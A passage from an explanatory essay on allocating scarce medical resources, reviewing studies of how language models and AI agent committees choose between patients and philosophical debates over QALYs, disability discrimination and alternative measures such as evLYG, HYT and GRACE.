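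The systems discussed so far have an explicit target or reward. A general-purpose language model has no formula for allocating organs, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its choices.

Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When two patients differed only in age, the models mostly chose the younger one, as most people did. The researchers then combined age (30 or 70), drinking habits and general health into eight patient profiles, which made 28 pairs. They compared the models' choices with those of 289 people.

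People weighed several traits. They usually gave age more weight than drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Four models each treated a single trait as decisive. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

The models also varied their answers much less than people did. In a set of 14 choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while the eight models with reported figures did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Most models rarely chose a coin toss when it was offered. Suppose 60% of doctors would give a kidney to the younger of two patients. If different doctors decided 1,000 such cases, about 400 kidneys would go to the older patient, but none would if a single model that always followed the majority decided them all. The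 majority's view may also be unfair, and US regulators restricted the use of age in pandemic triage.

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) separated age from expected benefit in *Same Facts, Different Updates*. They told four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) that two patients would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment worked. Person A had an 85% chance of success and Person B had 82.5%, so their expected gains were 17 and 16.5 QALYs. The models gave probabilities for how strongly they would recommend each patient. The researchers then repeated the question with one added fact about the two people.

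When the added fact was that A was younger than B, the models tended to shift further towards A. This fact would not have affected a system that maximised QALYs, since the question already gave both patients the same gain from successful treatment. The models might instead have treated a gain of 20 QALYs as unrealistic for an older person. Other facts shifted the models towards B, who had the lower expected gain, especially if B was a carer or had a low income. Sex made no meaningful difference, and disability was not among the eight traits tested.

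For 16 of the 32 combinations of model and trait, the size or direction of the shift also depended on whether the model could see its earlier answer. Three models usually moved more towards B when they could see it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash usually moved less. Two hospitals with the same medical facts could therefore get different recommendations if one updated a patient's record and ran the model again while the other started afresh. The effects were strongest when the patients' expected gains were close, and the added facts made no meaningful difference when the gap was 5 QALYs.

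In a third experiment, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations, running some both with and without extended reasoning. In their scenarios, one patient needed a kidney after heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or a poor diet, and the other had no such history. Models and people rated the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, at 4.43 and 4.42 on average on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose to allocate it at random.

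This seems to contradict the rare coin tosses in the earlier kidney study. The wording may be one reason. The newer scenarios included the detail that a patient had lost the treatment because of a "negative attribute", which could have made the models more cautious about unfairness. Extended reasoning brought most models' judgements of responsibility, but not their allocations, closer to people's. These results concern blame for illness, so they do not show how the models would treat someone with a lifelong disability.

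*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro on records of real people waiting for kidneys in the United States. For each of 20 kidneys, the models either chose one of 15 medically suitable candidates or ranked all 15. When the researchers removed information about blood type, height and weight, Gemini chose fewer Black candidates when picking one person but put more of them near the top when ranking all 15. Two audits that each used only one of these tasks could therefore reach opposite conclusions. The study compared results by gender and ethnicity, but not by age or disability.

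### Committees of AI agents

Some developers hope that several models with different roles will make better decisions than one. Bima Hasjim and colleagues simulated a liver-transplant committee in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in April 2026. As Kolbinger and Kather (2026) describe in *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care*, four AI agents played a liver specialist, a surgeon, a cardiologist and a social worker. The agents reviewed summaries of 8,412 cases and recommended a transplant if it was likely to improve survival at six months or a year. They were 98.2% accurate at identifying patients who should not have a transplant for medical reasons, 94.9% accurate at predicting benefit at six months and 92.0% accurate at one year.

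These figures are less impressive than they look. According to York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?*, the real patients had all received transplants, and the researchers created simulated patients with known reasons for refusal. About nine in ten liver recipients in the United States survive the first year, so a system that recommended everyone would probably have been right about 90% of the time on the one-year test. Measuring the benefit of a transplant also requires knowing how long patients would have lived without one, which recipients' records cannot show. The study included no real patients whom a committee had turned down, the people with the most to lose from a wrong refusal.

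Kolbinger and Kather report that the agents' decisions were fair overall, with slight disadvantages for women, Hispanic and multiracial patients, and people with bile duct diseases. The agents also recommended transplants less often for patients from better-off areas and for those with only a grade-school education. UHN, the Toronto hospital network where the researchers developed the system, reports in *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* that errors were largely related to cancer and complicated medical histories. Since disabled people often have complicated histories, that finding deserves a closer check.

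The simulated committee made yes-or-no recommendations, so it did not have to choose between two people who would both benefit. If the system instead ranked patients by survival gained, its objective would need attention too, because its one-year horizon could disadvantage younger patients even more than the UK's five-year one.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, made agents negotiate over resources that could not cover everyone. Two agents, running on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, debated for three rounds how to divide intensive care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing time among eight patients. One agent received texts about an ethical theory. The other had no such guidance or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. The theories included three that score an allocation from each patient's utility Uᵢ:

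- Utilitarian: Σᵢ Uᵢ
- Rawlsian: the lowest Uᵢ
- Prioritarian: Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ, with a larger weight wᵢ for disadvantaged patients

Suppose one allocation gives three patients utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher utilitarian total, 1.8 to 1.7. The second has the higher Rawlsian score, 0.5 to 0.1. It also has the higher prioritarian score, 2.2 to 1.9, if the third patient has a weight of 2 and the others 1.

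Chaki and colleagues found that the negotiated result could meet fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met. The agent with ethical guidance only partly corrected a biased partner. Agents did not consistently maximise the objective of their assigned theory, so a hospital cannot assume that a language model is following an objective just because staff wrote it into the instructions.

Using more agents did not reduce bias in a simulation of assigning hospital beds after a disaster. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of patients who differed only in a trait such as nationality, religion or body type. A single agent treated the two patients differently in 6.9% of pairs, and a team of nine did so in 6.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team's separate auditors missed 30% of the biased decisions.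 When they could review only one case at a time, they missed 44%, mainly because they never got to some cases. Arslan did not test age or disability.

### From vignettes to hospitals

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions that give the model a few clear facts and a choice to make. A doctor facing the same choice could examine the patients again, ask what they want or look for a bed at another hospital. Vignettes also leave out the staff who would read the model's recommendation, so they cannot show how often a biased answer would change a patient's care. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested and may answer differently.

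Collecting more answers does not solve these problems. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) gathered 30,618 choices from a GPT-5 chat model, holding clinical need and expected benefit equal. A sample that large allows precise estimates of how social traits affect the model's answers, but all the choices came from seven vignettes and one model on a single day.

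Murray and colleagues note that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation announced work in 2024 on using language models and other generative AI in organ allocation. But Kolbinger and Kather write that researchers have not yet tested systems of clinical AI agents prospectively, on new patients as they arrive.

Tests on real emergency records are closer to clinical use, and their results are mixed. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models performed better than conventional machine learning when data were missing or the patient population changed. That could help people with incomplete records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 patients at a university hospital, and none agreed with the physicians closely enough to work alone. But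 agreement with physicians is an imperfect test, because a model that matched them exactly would also repeat any tendency they had to underestimate disabled patients' symptoms.

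## Is it fair to let the greatest total benefit decide who is treated?

Suppose a hospital had a triage model without these faults that correctly predicted how long and how well every patient would live. The staff would still have to decide whether the patient with the most to gain should always come first. Philosophers and health economists have argued about this since the 1980s, often using cases with only two patients.

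Suppose patients A and B from the first section need the same ventilator to survive. They are the same age and have the same illness, but B also has a lasting disability that the ventilator does not affect. In each row of the table, the disability changes one thing about B's prospects. The last three columns show what would be lost in 100 such choices if hospitals tossed a coin instead of always choosing A.

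| What differs | A's prospects | B's prospects | Lives lost | Life-years lost | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 10 years at 0.9 | 10 years at 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Length of life | 10 years at 0.9 | 5 years at 0.9 | 0 | 250 | 225 |
| Chance of survival | 80% chance of 10 years at 0.9 | 40% chance of 10 years at 0.9 | 20 | 200 | 180 |

The three losses are fairly similar when measured in QALYs, but only the last row shows a loss when measured in lives. When only quality of life differs, the coin toss loses no benefit unless B's years really are worth less than A's.

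### The case for the largest total

Harris (1987) attacked the QALY in *QALYfying the value of life*, and Alan Williams, a health economist who had helped develop it, replied on the article's last page. Williams held that an improvement in health has the same value whoever gets it, and that a health service should provide it "unless it prevents a greater improvement being offered to someone else". This is a kind of equality, because 6 QALYs count as 6 whether they go to A or to B. Williams also thought that anyone who rejects this rule must accept the sacrifices that rejecting it imposes on other patients, who are often unidentified.

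In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995), Singer, McKie and colleagues based their reply to Harris on the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's test of what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. *QALYs and the original position*, a set of lecture notes from a Pomona College philosophy course, works through one of their examples numerically. Otto and Richard need the same donor heart, which would give Otto 20 years and Richard 38. Someone with an equal chance of being either man can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 years if the heart always goes to the one who would live longer, and 14.5 years if a coin toss decides.

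Harris replied that everyone has an equal interest in going on living, so people behind the veil would have no reason to prefer saving Richard. He also argued that a lottery makes everyone eligible for survival, while allocating by QALYs makes only half eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues answered in *Another peep behind the veil* that a person who is eligible for a 50% chance still has a 50% chance. They are right about that, since one man dies under either rule.

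The veil of ignorance has a different weakness, which is that it treats a conflict between two people as a gamble taken by one. Always choosing A is a good bet for someone who might turn out to be either patient. But a person who has been disabled since birth never had a chance of being in A's position, so they only lose from the rule.

Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. This does not help Harris with the heart, because the worst outcome is death either way, but it does help him when life-saving treatment competes with treatment that improves quality of life. Harris cites a BBC calculation that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis or 266 from hip replacements. Rawls's rule favours dialysis, because the worst outcome of funding it is that someone lives with a bad hip, while the worst outcome of funding hip replacements is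 that someone dies.

### An equal claim to go on living

Harris accepts QALYs as a way to choose between treatments for one patient but objects to using them to choose between patients. A patient might prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort, but that does not commit them to dying so that someone else can have the healthy year.

In Harris's main example, seven people will die without treatment. Six of them would each gain one year from it. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs as much as treating five of the others. Maximising QALYs favours George, because treating those five would add only five years in total. Five people would then die for a net gain of two years. Harris thinks this choice gives no value to their lives, because the value of a life is mainly its value to the person living it.

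He therefore wants hospitals to save as many lives as they can, however long or well the survivors will live. He would have no preference between A and B if they differed only in quality or length of life. The choice is harder for him if B is less likely to survive, because his duty to save the most lives favours A, but his principle that everyone who wants to live has an equal claim favours neither.

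The blog post *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) points out that Harris's view awkwardly implies that giving two 90-year-olds another month matters more than giving a teenager several decades. Harris allows that a few hours or days may not be worth having, but he leaves that judgement to the patient, and many people would want the month.

Harris also denies that most shortages are unavoidable. Society pays for fair trials whatever they cost, and he thinks it should treat life-saving care similarly, even if the money comes from the defence budget. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who treats a health budget as fixed. It does not help a doctor who has too few ventilators tonight, and no budget can guarantee enough donor livers.

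### Tossing a coin

The philosopher John Taurek went further than Harris in his 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?* Andrade (2024), in *Ethical Shortcomings of QALY*, describes the essay's central case, in which a drug can save either five people or one man, David. None of the five would lose more by dying than David would. Taurek concluded that he should give each of the six an equal chance by tossing a coin.

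Taurek argued, in part, that because a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, anyone else may also choose to save the man's arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that only the man himself has this permission. A doctor choosing between patients is not protecting their own body, so the permission would not apply.

The philosopher Ben Bradley uses a story about Batman to test the principle that everyone should get the highest equal chance of being saved. The Joker will divide three hostages at random into a pair and a single person, and Batman must say in advance which group he will save. Choosing the pair satisfies the principle, because it gives each hostage a two-thirds chance. But if Batman already knew who was in each group, the principle would require him to toss a coin, which would give each hostage a one-half chance and save 1.5 people on average instead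 of 2.

These objections are about saving different numbers of people, so they do not count against tossing a coin for a single ventilator when A and B are equally likely to survive. John Broome gave a better reason for tossing a coin in *Fairness* (1990). When people have equal claims to something that cannot be shared, a lottery gives the loser a real chance of getting it. Broome also thought that a large enough benefit can outweigh fairness, so he could defend QALYs, with some reservations, as a measure of benefit, which he set out to do in *Qalys* (1993).

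When patient A has an 80% chance of survival if treated and patient B has a 40% chance, choosing fairly between them means saving fewer people. Always treating A saves 80 people in 100 such choices, while a coin toss saves 60. A lottery that gave A two chances in three would save about 67.

### Priority for the young and the worse off

In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) imagined one dialysis place that could go to a 70-year-old widower who lives alone or to a 40-year-old mother of three. One argument for choosing the mother, called the fair innings argument, is that the widower has already had a full span of life and she has not. This argument doesn't depend on her children or on how long she would survive. Harris gave it some weight, although he opposed ranking patients by life expectancy.

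Fair innings can conflict with counting life-years. If a 30-year-old would gain 5 years from a treatment and a 65-year-old would gain 15, counting life-years favours the older patient, while fair innings favours the younger one. Fair innings favours neither A nor B, even when A would live longer, because they are the same age.

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Andrade argues that disabled people should therefore come first, and that QALYs put them last. If B counts as worse off, whether B comes first depends on how much extra weight a benefit to B gets. When only quality of life differs, it would have to count for more than 1.5 times as much as the same benefit to A. Older people might not gain from this view, because if "worse off" refers to a person's whole life, an 80-year-old has already had more than most, and benefits to them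 would count for less.

### Does a disability make a life worse?

Andrade assumes that B is worse off than A, which many disability theorists deny. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen, 2025) summarises the "mere-difference" view that disabled lives are different but not intrinsically worse, and that most of the disadvantage comes from a society designed for other people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has defended this view. If B's 0.6 partly reflects buildings without ramps and employers who will not hire wheelchair users, a hospital that uses the figure disadvantages B again because of those same failures.

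Disabled people's own high ratings of their lives support this view. So does an analysis by Stephen Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter that Nielsen draws on in *Disability Discrimination and Patient-Sensitive Health-Related Quality of Life* (2022). They considered four disabilities and four things that most theories say make life go well: happiness, good relationships, knowledge and achievement. People with those disabilities can, in principle, have most of these goods, but that does not show how many people do, or that every disability is the same, since chronic pain, for example, would be bad for someone in any society.

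Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects most strongly to negative utilities, which lead an economic evaluation to treat keeping some patients alive as a loss, even though most of those patients consider their lives well worth living.

The mere-difference view would remove A's advantage when the two patients differ only in quality of life, but it would also remove the prioritarian reason for treating B first. It does not settle whom to treat if B will die sooner or is less likely to survive. Harris's argument rests on B's wish to live, so it does not depend on this view. *Disability, vulnerability and assisted death* quotes other writing in which Harris treated disability as a source of suffering that can make it wrong to have a child.

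### Lippert-Rasmussen's trilemma

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Avoidance of Discrimination in Healthcare* (2022), sets out three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

- Rationing is justified only if it does not discriminate against older or disabled people.
- Rationing is justified only if it is cost-effective.
- Cost-effective rationing discriminates against older and disabled people.

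The last claim relies on the usual assumption that being cost-effective means getting the most QALYs from the money. Some defenders reject the claim because the QALY formula includes neither age nor disability. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that this rules out only direct discrimination, not indirect.

Other defenders say that health agencies choose between treatments, not patients. But some treatments are mainly for conditions of old age. And if getting the most QALYs is a good reason to choose one treatment over another, it is also a reason to choose one patient over another. Triage protocols and the UK's liver score are used to choose between patients, so this defence would not apply to them anyway.

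Another possible solution is to give extra weight to older or disabled people's QALYs. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a future disease that can strike at any age and puts people into a coma for 20 years, with a vaccine that costs much more to give to older people. With enough extra weight for age, the health service would vaccinate older people first and protect fewer people, although every victim loses the same 20 years. Everyone would then face a higher lifetime risk of the coma. This is a good argument against large age weights, but it depends on everyone expecting to grow old. Most people will never have B's disability, so the argument is weaker against weights for disability.

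Lippert-Rasmussen argues that cost-effective rationing discriminates, then asks whether this discrimination is unjust. Critics say it treats disabled people's lives as worth less. He replies that it compares the gains from treatment, not the lives themselves, and illustrates this with an invented population. Treatment would take disabled people from 50 years at a quality rating of 0.4 to 70 years at 0.8, a gain of 36 QALYs each. Non-disabled people would go from 70 years at 0.9 to 80 years at 0.95, a gain of 13. Cost-effectiveness favours the disabled group because they gain more, even though their lives would still be shorter and have a lower rating.

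This reply is weaker in the ventilator case. A patient who would otherwise die gains all of their remaining life, so comparing gains means comparing the lives A and B have left. Lippert-Rasmussen also notes that women live longer than men, so saving a young woman usually gains more QALYs, yet critics do not say that using QALYs denies men's equal worth. But Harris warned in 1987 that QALYs could systematically favour one sex. The comparison with men also concerns length of life, so it does not justify a lower rating for each of B's years.

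The double jeopardy argument's central objection is that using QALYs to set priorities compounds an earlier misfortune. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that this cannot explain what is wrong with disadvantaging older people, since living a long time is not a misfortune. He adds that patients lose priority because they gain few QALYs, not because they are disabled. But B's disability is the only reason B would gain fewer QALYs.

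He also considers the philosopher Deborah Hellman's theory that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. He concedes that rationing by QALYs may demean disabled people now, but argues that this depends on what people take such rationing to mean, which could change.

Lippert-Rasmussen resolves the contradiction by rejecting the claim that rationing must be cost-effective. Societies do not distribute jobs, school places or houses solely to produce the most well-being, because they also care about merit, equal opportunity and property. He sees no reason why healthcare should be different. Cost-effectiveness would still matter, but a health service could justifiably spend more on disabled and older patients than it would if it maximized QALYs. His solution leaves open how much health the service should give up to do this.

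### Leaving quality out but keeping length

In a 2022 article, Nielsen proposes keeping cost-effectiveness but changing how it measures quality of life. In his example, two patients have the same fatal illness and would each live 60 more years if cured, but one has an unrelated disability with a utility of 0.9. The standard calculation gives that patient 54 QALYs and the other 60. Nielsen would count only how well the treatment works against the illness, from the patient's own point of view, so both would get 60. A disability could still lower the figure if it made the treatment less effective.

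His argument draws on the philosopher Frances Kamm, who observed that someone whose only available life is rated 0.5 may reasonably want it as much as they would want a life rated 1. It also draws on Brock's point that a diabetes treatment can work equally well for a blind patient and a sighted one.

If a year with paraplegia counts as a full year, curing paraplegia seems to gain nothing. Nielsen answers that the cure would still count for a lot, because the measure is based on what each treatment does for the patient. But the totals then become inconsistent. Suppose paraplegia has a utility of 0.6. Saving a paraplegic patient's life would count as 1 per year, and curing the paraplegia would add 0.4, for a total of 1.4. Saving someone who was never disabled would count as only 1, although both patients end up in full health.

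John, Millum and Wasserman call this kind of conflict the "QALY trap" in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*. *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, treats discrimination as one of four unpalatable results that any approach to rationing has to face, and removing one tends to produce another.

In *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, Nielsen (2025) calls it quantitative discrimination when disabled people rank lower because they will die sooner, and qualitative discrimination when they rank lower because each year of their lives is rated lower. He thinks the quantitative kind is easier to justify.

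In his example, a health service can treat one of two groups of ten people. One group includes one disabled person and the other includes five. Treatment gives each non-disabled person 20 years of life and each disabled person 15 years, with a quality rating of 0.8. The totals are 192 and 160 QALYs. Of the 32-QALY difference, 20 come from length of life and 12 from the lower rating. Under Nielsen's view, the group with fewer disabled people would still come first, but by 20 life-years.

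It is hard to explain why length of life should count if quality of life should not. Kamm's observation does not explain it, because a person who can gain only five years may want them as much as someone else wants ten. Samuel Kerstein argues that respecting people means preserving them for as long as possible. Nielsen objects that this would also justify forcing people to give up smoking or dangerous sports.

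Nielsen argues that nobody has the authority to judge how much a disability reduces another person's interest in living, but everyone can see that ten years is more than five. He compares two children who are equally keen to play the piano. If one could play for ten years and the other for only one, he would give the piano to the first, regardless of which played better. The example is persuasive, but the child who misses out does not die. It also assumes that one child's years can be weighed against another's, which Harris denies when lives are at stake. Nielsen claims only that counting length is more justifiable than counting quality, and accepts that both might be wrong.

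### Which reasons does the public accept?

Albertsen and colleagues tested whether any of the usual reasons would persuade the public. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,100 UK adults, chosen to be broadly representative. Each read one of seven versions of a story about Adam and Bob, who have an equal need for cataract surgery. Bob also has arthritis, which the story describes as a mobility disability. The hospital treats only Adam, because treating Bob would be less cost-effective.

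Five versions each emphasised a different reason: people with arthritis have shorter lives, have a lower quality of life, contribute less to the economy, benefit less from the surgery, or cost more to treat. The other two gave no particular reason, and one of these called arthritis a "condition" instead of a disability. Participants then answered six questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how wrong the decision was.

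Participants thought it was wrong in every version of the story. The average rating ranged from 5.52, when the reason was the cost of treatment, to 5.81, when the story emphasised no reason. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Shorter life expectancy scored 5.55 and lower quality of life 5.74, so the experiment doesn't clearly support Nielsen's view that length of life is a better reason than quality of life.

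The study does not refute that view either. In every version, participants first read that arthritis reduces life expectancy, quality of life and employability, which may have weakened the effect of emphasising one of them. Albertsen and colleagues also acknowledge that scores so close to the top of the scale leave little room for differences. Cataract surgery is cheap, so participants may have seen no good reason to refuse it to Bob, and they did not have to decide who would go without if he were treated. People might answer differently about a single ventilator, although the researchers see no reason to expect them to be more tolerant of discrimination in an emergency.

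### What can be added together?

Harris and Williams both add up benefits to different people. Harris thinks saving two lives is better than saving one, so he adds lives, while Williams adds years of life, adjusted for quality. Of the philosophers discussed here, only Taurek refuses to add at all, and he would toss a coin to decide between saving David and saving a thousand people. Adding everything creates the opposite problem, because small benefits to many people can outweigh saving a life. Andrade compares saving one 35-year-old man's life with treating erectile dysfunction in 200 others, and treating the 200 could well produce more QALYs for the same money.

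People who agree that lives should be added up can still disagree about whether to count the years each person would gain. If A would live for 10 years after treatment and B for 5, Harris would say that each stands to lose everything, so neither has the stronger claim. Nielsen would say that A's extra years are a reason to choose A, though other reasons might outweigh it. A hospital following the US pandemic guidance would rank A and B equally, because it could not consider long-term survival. The UK's liver score counts length of life and ignores quality, as Nielsen's argument suggests it should. It would also rank A and B equally, but only because it stops counting at five years, and with a ten-year horizon it would rank A first.

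## Can the objective be rewritten to protect individuals, and what does that cost?

Harris wanted B to have as strong a claim to a ventilator as A, but his view gives little weight to treatments that improve life without saving it. Economists have looked for a single measure that values B's life as much as A's and still counts the benefits of those treatments. All their proposals involve trade-offs, as do the rules developers can use to protect groups of patients when training a model.

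### The QALY trap

As Nielsen's proposal showed, it is hard to count a cure as a benefit under a measure that values disabled and non-disabled lives equally. John and colleagues illustrate this QALY trap with two people who will die without a liver transplant and would each live 20 years with one. Valentina, who is otherwise healthy, would gain 20 QALYs, while Deepak, who is paraplegic and has a utility of 0.55, would gain 11.

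If saving Deepak as he is counts as much as saving Valentina, then curing him as well must either add nothing or make saving him count more than saving her. Anyone who rejects both conclusions has to give up one of the assumptions behind them.

In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord imagine two 20-year-olds with a fatal disease and enough treatment for one. Alice would live 45 years, blind. Beth could have 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight, and she prefers the 35. Treating Alice means passing over a larger benefit, since Beth could have 60 years in the same condition. Giving Beth the 60 years overrides her wishes and helps nobody. Giving her the 35 years means choosing them over 45 years for Alice, who would be blind. Beckstead and Ord think this last option is the least bad, and they give up the belief that the two lives are equally worth saving.

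John and colleagues reply that it can be right to choose a smaller benefit if it goes to someone who is worse off. They add that Beth's preference between her own two options does not give her a stronger claim than Alice has.

Peter Ubel and colleagues suggested that a payer should value all lives equally when saving them and value cures only when no life is at stake. John and colleagues object that the payer would then spend more on one treatment that saves a patient and another that cures them than on a single treatment that does both.

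### Three replacement measures

Take a patient who would live T₀ years at utility u₀ without treatment and T₁ years at utility u₁ with it. When a treatment extends life, the main replacements for the QALY work out the gain as follows:

evLYG = (u₁ − u₀) × T₀ + 0.851 × (T₁ − T₀)

HYT = (u₁ − u₀) × T₁ + (T₁ − T₀)

GRACE = [(W(u₁) − W(u₀)) × T₀ + W(u₁) × (T₁ − T₀)] ÷ W(d)

As in the Duchenne calculations, evLYG counts each added year at 0.851. Health Years in Total (HYT) counts each added year as 1 and adds any improvement in quality separately. In Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE), d is the patient's utility before the illness, and W is a curve that usually flattens as health improves, so the same improvement counts for more in someone who is very ill. These formulas are simplified from those in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla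 and Doctor, 2024), which use a separate survival probability for each year.

The table applies them to the liver patients, assuming both would die immediately without a transplant. For GRACE, W is the square root.

| Who gets the liver | QALYs | evLYG | HYT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valentina | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Deepak, still paraplegic | 11 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Deepak, also cured | 20 | 17 | 29 | 27 |

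All three replacements give Deepak the same priority as Valentina. Under evLYG, curing him adds no value. Under HYT and GRACE it does, but saving and curing Deepak is then worth more than saving Valentina, so none of the three avoids the trap.

### What evLYG leaves out

The National Council on Disability's *Alternatives to QALY-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Determining the Value of Prescription Drugs* (2022) records a dispute between a disability group, which said that evLYG ignores quality of life, and a team of health economists, who said it does not. They disagreed because evLYG counts improvements in quality of life during the years a patient would have lived anyway, but not during the years that treatment adds.

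This produces the same oddity as Ubel's proposal. If one drug saved Deepak and a later drug cured his paraplegia, the first would score 17 and the second 9 under evLYG, a total of 26, but a single drug that did both would score 17.

ICER has made evLYG its usual measure of health gain. ICER's *2023 Value Assessment Framework* also keeps the QALY, partly because it may sometimes better reflect how severely ill patients weigh quality of life against length. Under the framework, ICER calculates the prices at which a drug would cost $100,000 and $150,000 per evLYG and per QALY.

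Changing the measure without changing the threshold commits a payer to spending more. In the Duchenne calculations, evLYG raised the gain from delaying death almost fivefold. A payer with a fixed budget would have to lower its threshold. Drugs that improve quality of life without extending life would then be harder to justify, because their evLYG gain is the same as their QALY gain.

PIPC, a US patient-advocacy group, also objects that evLYG disadvantages people with a lower life expectancy, since they have fewer years to gain.

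### Contradictions in evLYG and HYT

Both evLYG and HYT can give inconsistent results when the standard treatment changes. Lakdawalla and Doctor show this with an old treatment, X, and two new drugs, Y and Z. Y greatly improves survival and quality of life. Z gives slightly longer survival than Y but a much worse quality of life in the second of three years. Lakdawalla and Doctor count each added year as 1, and the QALY figures follow from the same data.

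| Comparison | evLYG | HYT | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y instead of X | 2.61 | 4.29 | 2.29 |
| Z instead of X | 2.84 | 4.35 | 2.13 |
| Z instead of Y | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Measured by evLYG and HYT, Z improves on X more than Y does, yet replacing Y with Z does harm. A payer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Z depending on whether Y was already in use. Measured by QALYs, Y is better in every comparison.

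A second contradiction arises because evLYG and HYT revert to ordinary QALYs when a treatment does not extend life. At the point where the formula changes, a new drug can look worse than an old treatment but better than an improved version of that treatment. This contradiction matters less in practice, since the gains and losses in the examples are smaller than 0.01 of a year. All the figures are invented, so they show that contradictions can happen but not how often they would affect a real decision.

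HYT also breaks a rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. John and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule proposed by Frances Kamm. Staff following it are about to toss a coin between a healthy patient and a chronically ill one when a second chronically ill patient arrives. The same treatment would restore this patient to full health, so the staff send the first ill patient away and toss the coin between the other two. The healthy patient wins. The first ill patient lost an even chance of treatment only because the second arrived, even though the second was not treated either. *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, a defence of HYT, argues that a measure can break such rules and still suit patients better.

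### What GRACE assumes

GRACE avoids these contradictions, but it protects disabled patients only under certain conditions. For a permanent disability to have no effect on the value of added life, the curve W must have a mathematical form called constant relative risk aversion. Doctor and Lakdawalla (2024), in *How To Advance The Debate Over QALYs*, say that GRACE removes disability discrimination entirely when it uses realistic preferences. They point to evidence that very sick people will pay more for a small improvement and prefer a small chance of a large benefit, while healthy people prefer a more certain benefit. The National Council on Disability wanted better data on these attitudes and warned that they differ between people with different disabilities. Lakdawalla has received fees from several drug companies, which would often get higher prices under GRACE.

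The protection also depends on when the disability began. If Deepak had become paraplegic in the same accident that destroyed his liver, his utility before the accident would have been 1, and saving him would count for about 15 instead of 20.

The reason for dividing by W(d) is also questionable. In the model, people with a disability benefit less from the other things they could buy, so they are willing to give up more money for health. This greater willingness to pay exactly cancels the lower value of their years in the model. This makes some sense for setting drug prices, but it is a weak reason for treating Deepak and Valentina equally, because they are not bidding for the liver.

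### Extra weight for people who have had less health

John and colleagues prefer a moderate prioritarianism applied to people's whole lives. In their example, Cecile and Roberto are both 40, and each will die without treatment or live 40 more years with it. Cecile has always been in full health. Roberto was born with a disease that halves his quality of life. Treating Cecile gives her a lifetime total of 80 QALYs and leaves Roberto with 20, while treating Roberto gives them 40 each. John and colleagues think the equal result can be better, although it totals 20 fewer QALYs. If Roberto could live only four more years, gaining 2 QALYs, they would treat Cecile.

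One way to put this into numbers is to multiply each gain by a weight:

weighted gain = QALYs gained × (lifetime QALYs without the treatment)⁻ᵉ

The parameter e measures aversion to inequality. At e = 0, the formula maximises QALYs. In a new example, A can expect 70 lifetime QALYs without the treatment and would gain 5 from it, while B can expect 35 and would gain 4. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the table sets A's weight at 1.

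| e | A's weighted gain | B's weighted gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 0.32 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | B |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | B |

B comes first once e exceeds about 0.32, and putting B first lowers the total by 1 QALY. Cecile and Roberto tie at a higher value, e = 1, because the gap between their gains is larger (40 QALYs for her and 20 for him). Any two people of the same age also tie at e = 1 if one has a lifelong disability that lowers the value of every year, past and future, by the same proportion. The disability still counts against that person when e is below 1 and counts in their favour when e is above 1.

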